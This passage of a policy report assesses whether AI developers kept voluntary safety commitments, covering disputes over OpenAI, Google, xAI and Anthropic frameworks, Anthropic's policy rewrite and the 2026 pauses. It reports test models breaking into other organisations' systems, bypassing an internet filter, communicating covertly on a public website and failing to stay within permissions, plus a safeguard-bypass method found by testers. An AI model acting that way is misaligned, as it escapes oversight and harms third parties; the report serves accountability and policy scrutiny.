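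The study is less useful for telling the leading developers apart. OpenAI beat Anthropic by a single indicator, a gap too small to be meaningful given that the two scorers initially disagreed on a quarter of their judgements. OpenAI's lead of five indicators over Meta and Amazon is more informative. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies to show that they had red-teamed for every danger the pledge lists. Only those two got credit for sharing information with the government, based on agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, direct access to their models.

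Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper's results section gives an average of 22.9%, which can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%.) Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting disloyal insiders. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, and half scored zero.

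The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies made no models that produce either and got their points automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

The researchers stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, before most companies had published a safety framework and before any of the disputes below. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with newer evidence, so an official who quotes the 53% figure today should give its date.

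### Scoring silence as failure

The main objection to the study is that a company could protect its model weights well and still score zero because it didn't disclose how. Companies have decent reasons to keep security details private, and they promised to publish information in only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. Wang and colleagues accept both points. They reply that it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the commitments were prominent public promises and the companies say they support transparency. They add that each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, which suggests that others could disclose more without making theft easier.

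This reply justifies asking companies for evidence, but a company that provides none hasn't necessarily broken its promise. The 53% is best read as the share of the pledge for which companies had published evidence of doing something. It isn't a strict minimum, because the researchers sometimes scored generously. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

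Asking the companies whether they kept the pledge would not have settled whether they did. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting. Salesforce said it rewarded outsiders who find weaknesses, but didn't say that the rewards covered its AI systems.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

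On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. It was the first model the company treated as having reached its "High" threshold for hacking. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out.

At that threshold, the Preparedness Framework requires security for the weights, protection against misuse, and safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". The misalignment safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them while their staff are using it.

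The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had tracked xAI's missed deadline, claimed that OpenAI launched the model without the misalignment safeguards and so broke California's law, which by then required large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied and that the model had completed its full testing and governance process (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

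The two sides agree on most of the facts. OpenAI's system card describes a system that monitors its staff's use of Codex, but only after the model has acted, and OpenAI concedes that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. OpenAI says it didn't need such a report because the misalignment safeguards apply only to a model that combines High hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It called the framework's wording on this "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

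The framework gives this reading some support. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in its table of thresholds, but in the column that describes the danger. The column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. A separate entry on autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capabilities in any area, and a reader could reasonably take that to apply only to autonomous models. OpenAI's reading plausibly explains why the safeguard exists, but it isn't the natural reading of the requirement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

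The Midas Project's claim also has a weakness. The disputed requirement concerns use inside OpenAI, so the public release alone did not break it. The critics need to show that OpenAI's staff were using the model on a large scale. The system card suggests they were, since it mentions a "large-scale monitoring system" covering all internal use of Codex with the company's standard tools, but it doesn't give the number of users.

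OpenAI's defence also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, which the company admits it had no robust way to test. It relied instead on substitute tests and staff judgement. OpenAI assumed the model had dangerous hacking ability because it couldn't rule this out, but it did not take the same precaution with autonomy, where that assumption would have triggered the disputed safeguards.

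OpenAI probably did not do what its framework said, though it kept other parts of the same promise. It introduced new protections against misuse with this model, although it was unsure the model had crossed the threshold. It also explained its reading of the disputed sentence on launch day, but it could have rewritten the sentence before then. California's attorney general would have to decide whether to pursue OpenAI under the state's law, and his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

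### Google's safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which is Google's name for a system card. It published a short card on 16 April and a fuller one later that month. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. By that standard the card was early, because the model became generally available in June. But within days of the release, Google had offered the experimental version to anyone with a free account, so people were using the model weeks before they could read about the tests.

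In August 2025, sixty UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked its models.

Neither the Seoul pledge nor the White House pledge sets a deadline for publishing a report. Google was late by any ordinary standard, since safety reports are meant to let people judge a model they are being offered, but it's harder to show that Google broke a specific promise. A rule requiring the report on the day the public gets access, whatever the company calls the release, would have prevented the argument.

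A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's piece for The Midas Project, reports that the update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told The Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model. It later added that it had run more safety tests and that they supported the launch.

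Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days after the update, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on it. If so, Google may still have done the promised tests on time, but people using Deep Think that week could not have read the results.

### xAI's numerical limit

Disputes about wording are easier to settle when a promise contains a number. Gallagher reports that xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test.

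xAI's justification was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for programming. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may matter more in such models, because they are more likely to act on their own. Programming models might still deserve a different test, but a legislator should ask xAI to point to the exception in its framework. Without one, this looks like a clearer breach than anything in the OpenAI or Google disputes. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

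### Anthropic's stricter safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic kept an important promise when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It switched on its level 3 protections for the model as a precaution, because it couldn't show that the model was far enough below the threshold for biological weapons.

Besides the classifiers, the protections included tighter security for the weights, such as limits on how fast data could leave the company's servers. Because the weights are a very large file, slow transfers give staff more time to notice a theft. Anthropic had written down the condition and the response beforehand and acted on them at launch, as an if-then commitment requires.

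Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, which made the security half of the promise easier to keep. That half is also harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with an account could try to get past the classifiers, but the evidence that the security measures worked came mainly from Anthropic.

### The hacking incidents of 2026

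In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta disclosed a similar breakout. A company can follow its safety policy fully and still have an accident, so incidents like these don't necessarily mean that it broke a promise.

OpenAI is the company most likely to have breached a written commitment. Its promise to halt development at the "Critical" level also covers hacking. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to several experts, the models involved in the incident appeared to have reached that level. When asked, OpenAI did not answer directly. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

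A model can reach the framework's Critical level in two ways. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A few successful break-ins probably don't show that ability, and The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, acknowledged that this wording is open to dispute. The other is to devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets, given only a general goal. This fits the incident better, but it applies only if the targets were well defended and the strategy was new. OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a coming model. That does not establish whether the models in the July incident already had them.

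The stronger argument for a breach rests on the lower threshold, High. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July incident, as High for hacking. In February, OpenAI had defended itself by saying that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but the models in the July incident reportedly worked unaided for days. If so, OpenAI's own reading of its framework would seem to require misalignment safeguards for any large-scale internal use. OpenAI could still argue that a test is not a "deployment", or that it had suitable safeguards which failed. Outsiders can't settle either point from the published framework.

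The incidents mostly exposed a gap in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy has no threshold for hacking, so a model could break into a company's systems without crossing one. It does cover models that might sabotage their developers' work, but these models broke into other organisations' systems.

The commitments also shared a more general gap, since most of them cover what a company must do before it releases a model, whereas these models caused harm while the companies were testing them. In the 2023 White House pledge, the companies promise to test for hacking ability, but none of the eight promises covers containing the model during the test. The signatories addressed this in the September 2026 accord, which includes controls to stop models from breaking into other systems. California's law had a similar gap. The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that the OpenAI incident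 fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that OpenAI disclosed it anyway.

A company can break the law without breaking a voluntary commitment. The Iowa Attorney General, who leads a coalition of fifteen states, said OpenAI may have violated consumer protection, privacy and other laws.

### What members of Congress asked for

Members of Congress mostly asked for records. On 31 July, Republican and Democratic members of a House Homeland Security subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they questioned how rigorously the company secures and monitors its testing environments.

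On 10 August, Rep. Greg Casar and more than twenty colleagues wrote to Anthropic, and Casar led a similar letter to OpenAI. In the second letter, the members asked OpenAI to publish its logs of the incident and to answer detailed questions about the timeline by 24 August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Logs automatically record what a model did and when, so they are much better evidence than a company's summary.

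Both companies replied, but neither released the logs. Casar called both replies "insufficient" and set a new deadline of 15 September (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). He complained in particular that Anthropic had not said how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised environment. The number matters because repeated incidents would suggest that the safeguards don't work, whereas a single one could be bad luck. A company may have good reasons not to publish complete logs, which could help attackers, but those reasons don't explain why it can't give a number.

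In a letter dated 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He also asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learnt of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. OpenAI's answers would help show whether the oversight it describes in its framework works in practice.

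Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, and asked for a wide range of documents about the incident and OpenAI's internal policies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### What outsiders can check, and what external review would add

Without a company's cooperation, outsiders can check when it published a report, whether a published score exceeds a published limit, and how a released model responds to forbidden requests. Such checks showed that Google published its report weeks after releasing the model and that xAI's model scored above 50%. Outsiders can't check how a company protects its weights, whether it finished a test before deciding to release a model, or how its staff use unreleased models, and broken promises on these subjects could do the most damage.

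External reviewers can see some of this if the company gives them access. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.3-Codex and its safeguards before release. In about ten hours, its testers found a general method for bypassing the safeguards that succeeded on roughly 78% of a set of forbidden hacking requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI published the result and released the model anyway, arguing that its monitoring would still catch people who used such methods. The review gave the institute no say over the release, but it let the public weigh a specific weakness against OpenAI's assurances.

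The value of a review depends on what the reviewers see. After the July incident, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access to some of its records. Blumenthal's letter cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms and provided data on only one week. Other researchers then found signs that OpenAI's agents had been communicating on a public website for weeks. METR and Redwood may have described the week they reviewed accurately, but a reader who thought their findings covered the whole episode would have underestimated it. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused the reviewers any information, and argued that independent audits should be mandatory.

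A reviewer with full access could settle several of the disputes above. They could count the OpenAI employees who were using GPT-5.3-Codex in February, establish which safeguards were running at the time, and look up the date of Google's tests on Deep Think. They could also confidentially inspect how a company protects its model weights and publish only a verdict, which would largely answer the objection to scoring a company's silence as failure.

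Reviewers can't make up for a weak or unclear promise. Gallagher thinks Anthropic designed its Frontier Compliance Framework to be easy to satisfy, and so expects that an auditor would probably find the company in compliance. Even an auditor who knew every fact about GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to decide what OpenAI's sentence about internal deployment required. OpenAI made that decision itself, and no independent body had the authority to overrule it before the launch.

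## Do commitments hold when they become costly, and what does that show about a company?

Anthropic kept the main promises in its safety framework while the burden was manageable, and in February 2026 it dropped the most demanding one before having to act on it. Later that year, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held back some of their work. These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes give something up for safety, but a written threshold seems to have played a significant part in only one of them.

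### Why the cost of a promise matters

If a promise takes no money or effort to make, a careless company can make it as easily as a careful one. The economist Michael Spence worked out the general logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using job applicants as his example. An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, but can see whether the applicant has a degree. In Spence's model, a degree can identify the productive applicants even if they learned nothing useful getting it, as long as less productive people find it harder or more expensive to get. If everyone can get a degree equally easily, employers learn nothing from it.

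A company gives up fairly little by publishing a safety framework, so publishing one is a weak signal, and it can get weaker as more companies do it. Suppose there are ten developers, five careful and five careless, and outsiders can't tell them apart. At first, four careful companies and one careless one publish a framework, so a company with a framework has a 4/5 chance of being careful. Then the last careful company and three more careless ones publish too. The chance falls to 5/9, barely above the 1/2 chance for a developer picked at random.

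| Who has published | Chance that a publisher is careful | Chance that a non-publisher is careful |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 5 in 10 |
| Four careful, one careless | 4 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| Five careful, four careless | 5 in 9 | 0 in 1 |
| Everybody | 5 in 10 | – |

General practice may well have improved. If the careless companies run even half the tests they describe, the world is probably safer than when they ran none. Officials who want better practice across the industry should welcome the imitation, though they will need other evidence to tell most developers apart. A company that still refuses to publish will stand out more as the others join in.

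Anthropic encourages this kind of imitation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to seem a good fit, which would mislead rivals about what attracts people.

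A promise can quickly lose its value as a signal. In September 2026 Anthropic committed on its own to give independent evaluators the same access to its systems that employees have. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same. That is probably good for safety. It also means the promise no longer distinguishes the two companies, though what the evaluators see and publish still could.

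An expensive act is harder to copy, but how much harder depends on what the company gets in return. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reputation for care is worth $100 million to any developer. Delaying a model costs a careless company $150 million but a careful one only $60 million, because the careful company uses the time for safety work it wanted to do anyway, so only the careful company delays. If both are about to sell shares to the public and the reputation becomes worth $200 million, the careless company delays too, and outsiders can no longer tell them apart. To learn something from a delay, an official therefore needs to know what the company lost by it and what it stood to gain.

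### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until the company has safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. A company that takes this literally has to stop training and deploying such models if its safeguards fall behind, whatever its rivals are doing.

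Anthropic's promise always had an exception, and GovAI traces how that exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

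On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise with two lists. One contains what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping up its existing protections. The other contains what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low, including security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves. Anthropic says it will argue for the measures on the second list, but it doesn't promise to adopt them alone.

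GovAI describes the change as a different starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and promises to do more only in particular circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out three:

- Anthropic has a clear lead. It has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes its lead is significant.
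- Its rivals are careful. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if it can't yet do so.
- A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must make a "significant effort" to match it, but doesn't have to delay anything.

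The list leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic has not committed to delaying in that case, although it says it would strongly consider it. If it goes ahead mainly because the danger exists anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the decision. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards and what it has done to bring about regulation. This is a real procedure, but the company's own directors and trustees apply it.

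Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring the old promise. In April it clarified that it could pause whenever it thought appropriate, which Anthropic says had always been true. Later that month it gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. In May it rewrote its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. In July it stopped promising to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and promised instead to show them to at least 200 employees. Anthropic explained that it had grown and that some of the information was very sensitive. Both reasons are fair, but fewer employees can now object to what the company redacts.

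Anthropic has begun carrying out the new reporting duties. It published Risk Reports in February and August, and the August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how it covers unreleased models. Anthropic has also met some of the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early. It judged the system by comparing it with outside hackers paid to do the same job.

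This work is useful, but it isn't much of a costly signal, because Anthropic chose the goal, thought it had a moderate chance of reaching it, and decided for itself when it had. The goals are explicitly not hard commitments. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* (2026) calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That is a little too strong, since the duties to publish reports and commission a yearly review are specific enough that Anthropic could break them, but it is about right about when Anthropic would stop.

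### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said when it announced the rewrite that three things had gone wrong. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so an apparent crossing didn't persuade anyone else to act. Federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. And the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to introduce alone. It cited a RAND report that calls the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

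These rest on an argument about collective action. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is reasonable, but almost any developer can use it, because each one can regard itself as more careful than at least one rival. It also gets stronger as the stakes rise, so a company that accepts it will find it hardest to stop when stopping is most important. GovAI thinks the collective action problem is real, but concludes that if only regulation can solve it, Anthropic should push for stronger regulation than it was pushing for at the time.

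Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also objected that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause. There is some evidence that this was a real problem. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling it out took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Nothing suggests that anyone distorted the result, but a company is poorly placed to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold when saying so would set it back by months.

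One way to fix this is to remove the penalty, and another is to have someone outside the company answer the question. Karnofsky's point supports the second option at least as well as the first.

Karnofsky also thinks companies know too little to specify years in advance when they should pause. A rigid promise could force a company into a very expensive step that does little for safety. He accepts that one company could be right to pause alone in some circumstances, and he has privately written down what they might be. But in the political climate of early 2026, he expected a lone pause to make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money.

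GovAI thinks a pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously, and that it might have prompted others to act. Spence's logic supports this view, because people can't easily dismiss a warning as marketing when the company is losing a lot of money over it. But politicians might instead conclude that the company had misjudged the risk or was losing to competitors. No frontier developer had tried a long pause of this kind before the rewrite, so neither side could point to an example.

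### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic followed its own rules when it changed the policy, and it published the new text and explained the change before relying on it. The complaint is that Anthropic's staff had described the old promise as much firmer than it turned out to be.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects statements by Anthropic employees about the policy. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, once told a critic that the conditions under which the company would pause were "very clear". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he said he had meant only that it made clear where the lines were, not that they would never move. Oliver Habryka, who runs a forum popular with AI safety researchers, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, like Ulysses. Mowshowitz argues that people relied on this impression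 when they chose jobs and decided whether to support the company, and that Anthropic benefited from it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn". Drake Thomas, another employee who supports the new policy, gave the most persuasive response. He wrote that much of the original text, and many of his colleagues' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented the commitments as more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and included himself in the criticism.

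Neither Mowshowitz nor GovAI thinks Anthropic should have left in place a promise it would not carry out, and both prefer an open change to a silent breach. GovAI's first reaction was negative, but it became more favorable as it looked more closely at the new reports and goals. It was also less worried than others about losing the pause promise because it had never thought a pause likely. Mowshowitz accepts that abandoning the promise may have been right, but thinks a company that does so should still lose trust, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to be careful about what they promise.

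He overstates one point when he writes that Anthropic is now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first unless others have explicitly committed to hold back. Even without those commitments, the rule for when Anthropic has a clear lead would still require a delay. But that rule applies only with clear evidence about what rivals are secretly building, so he's probably right that it will rarely matter.

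The fairest description is that Anthropic changed a promise through an amendment procedure it had always published, but its staff had encouraged people to rely on the promise more than that procedure justified. A legislator who hears a company promise to stop should therefore read the section on amendments as carefully as the one on thresholds.

Anthropic had made smaller changes before. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed the delay and extended the interval to six months, saying that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests. It also dropped a 2023 promise to define its level 4 safeguards, and the tests that would show when they were needed, before training a model that required level 3. When it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed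 out that the promised definition was missing. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated".

All of these changes loosened a rule that had become inconvenient, though each had a plausible reason, and a new kind of policy ought to change as people learn from using it. The commitment Anthropic kept was to introduce level 3 protections, which it says it managed "at reasonable costs". This record suggests that Anthropic will spend real money and effort on a safeguard it has promised, but will rewrite a promise if keeping it would mean losing its place at the frontier of AI development.

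Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern, that without fixed thresholds danger could rise gradually, with no single moment when people would become alarmed. He compared this to boiling a frog. A Risk Report can describe the danger in detail every few months, but readers have to notice the trend themselves, which is harder than noticing that a company has had to stop work.

The same week as the rewrite, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until the end of that week to relax its limits on military use of its models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic's existing policies ruled out domestic surveillance and weapons that kill autonomously, and Mowshowitz credits the company with standing up for its position. Anthropic risked losing government business it wanted by defying the Pentagon over rules it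 had already written down. That is good evidence that its leaders will make sacrifices for some of their principles, but it doesn't show whether they would stop training a dangerous model, which would require a different sacrifice.

### What the other companies' competitor clauses allow

OpenAI's competitor clause is stricter than the one Anthropic had. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released or built a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. The change must not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI would judge for itself whether it met these conditions, but outsiders would at least know that it had used the clause.

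Google DeepMind set a looser condition in its February 2025 framework. It warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, and it didn't have to show that any particular rival had done something dangerous. Meta considers its competitors earlier, when it uses the "uniquely enable" test described above to decide whether a threshold applies.

All three have some justification. If anyone can already download a model that gives dangerous help, a second company that withholds the same help achieves little. But each company measures itself against the others, so if two of them use such a clause at once, each can cite the other as its reason. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far this can go.

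According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the AI Safety Index think promises to pause are getting weaker across the industry. In their view, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds, which they called "moving the goalposts".

The reviewers' finding is some evidence that companies rarely keep these promises when they face competition, though several of the reviewers campaign for stricter rules. The four companies' policies still differ. OpenAI's written policy still requires it to halt development at its "Critical" level, whereas Anthropic has no equivalent rule outside its scenarios about competitors. An official who asked only whether each company had weakened its promise would get the same answer for all four and miss this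 difference.

GovAI worried in the spring that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse. It is unclear from Axios's report whether they did. OpenAI can't have been copying it, because OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025, before the rewrite.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, companies paused some of their most valuable work, which many critics had thought they would never do. Whether these pauses show that commitments hold depends on what caused each one.

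OpenAI's decision on 7 August looks the most like a company acting on its commitment. OpenAI said it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Its framework requires a halt at that level, so the pause at least resembles the rule, but it covered only the work that failed the new controls. OpenAI had also just learnt that its models had broken into another company's systems, which would have given it good reason to tighten its controls without any framework. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, so the commitment can't have delayed the model by more than a few weeks.

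That same August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In this kind of training, a model improves by trial and error, and OpenAI was using it to prepare models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Both decisions followed the July break-in. Two weeks is a noticeable delay in an industry that moves this fast, but the break-in would be enough to explain the pause even without a prior promise.

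The September pause was much broader. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), a model in training got around a filter meant to restrict its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's models had probed US government websites. Both reports attribute the pause to incidents, and neither mentions a threshold that required it.

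The best evidence of restraint is probably OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped the planned October launch because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had the model, which is what a framework is supposed to achieve.

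OpenAI still had other reasons to hold the model back. It faced investigations in Washington after the summer's break-ins, and releasing a model it knew might exceed its instructions would have been legally dangerous. Customers might not have wanted such a model either. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had only just launched, so it lost less than a company with nothing else to offer. About seven weeks later, by 17 November, it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a headline carried with Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). An official could ask OpenAI whether the new model passed the test that the withheld model failed, and whether the test had changed.

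Anthropic's pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both steps followed break-ins by its own models. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking, so it can't have required the pause. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at an important cost. A few weeks without some of its training environments probably doesn't qualify.

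Meta's delay is the weakest case. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had held back a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and an example of a company restraining itself helps that argument. He may have been truthful, but companies often delay products, and without a test result or a rule that the model failed to meet, outsiders can't tell this delay from an ordinary one.

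Commercial interest could have encouraged all of these decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, as in the invented example where even a careless company delays. The planned share sales also matter for interpreting Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that progress had become much faster since about the summer and that safety work needed time to catch up. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), the commentator Alberto believes him but notes that others saw a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale. Alberto also points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were well ahead of everyone else. A slowdown that applied to everyone would protect that lead, so Amodei risked little by calling for one. A company risks more by giving outside evaluators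 the access of an employee, because they may find something embarrassing.

The pauses suggest that these companies will stop when something has visibly gone wrong and continuing would also put them at risk. That is more than the strongest critics of voluntary commitments predicted. But frameworks are meant to make a company stop before anyone gets hurt, and most of these pauses came after somebody else's systems had been broken into. The pauses also don't distinguish OpenAI from Anthropic very well, because both had accidents and both paused something. They don't prove that Google or xAI is less careful either, because a company that hasn't had a similar accident, or hasn't disclosed one, hasn't faced the same choice.

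### The threshold Anthropic reached in November 2026

The new policy faced its first serious test within nine months. On 2 November, Anthropic warned in its share sale documents that it might soon reach its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company had not yet found any current model to exceed it. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that Anthropic treated the threshold as met in the 10 November version of the documents. Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading on 19 November.

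Anthropic may not have discovered anything new in those eight days. The threshold can apply even if the company only expects progress to double in speed, and Playtech describes the change as a reassessment of where the next models are heading. There is no evidence that Anthropic has a model that can improve itself without people.

Under the 2025 policy, a very similar threshold required security against state-backed thieves. Anthropic would have had to put that security in place, hold back, or publicly invoke its exception for competitors. Under the current policy, it mainly has to carry out the security projects, monitoring and outside review described earlier, and the security projects had already started by April. The rewrite therefore seems to have made a practical difference, because reaching the threshold did not trigger an automatic stop.

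It is hard to judge whether the announcement was a costly signal. A company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors in a share sale, so the statement deserves more weight than a blog post. Telling investors that a danger threshold has been reached could frighten them off, but it could also attract them. Techkoll reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and is a fierce critic of Anthropic, claims the company warns the public about uncontrollable AI while privately presenting self-improving AI to investors as its competitive advantage. Anthropic's founders did acknowledge in a letter to investors that developing AI safely might require slowing it down.

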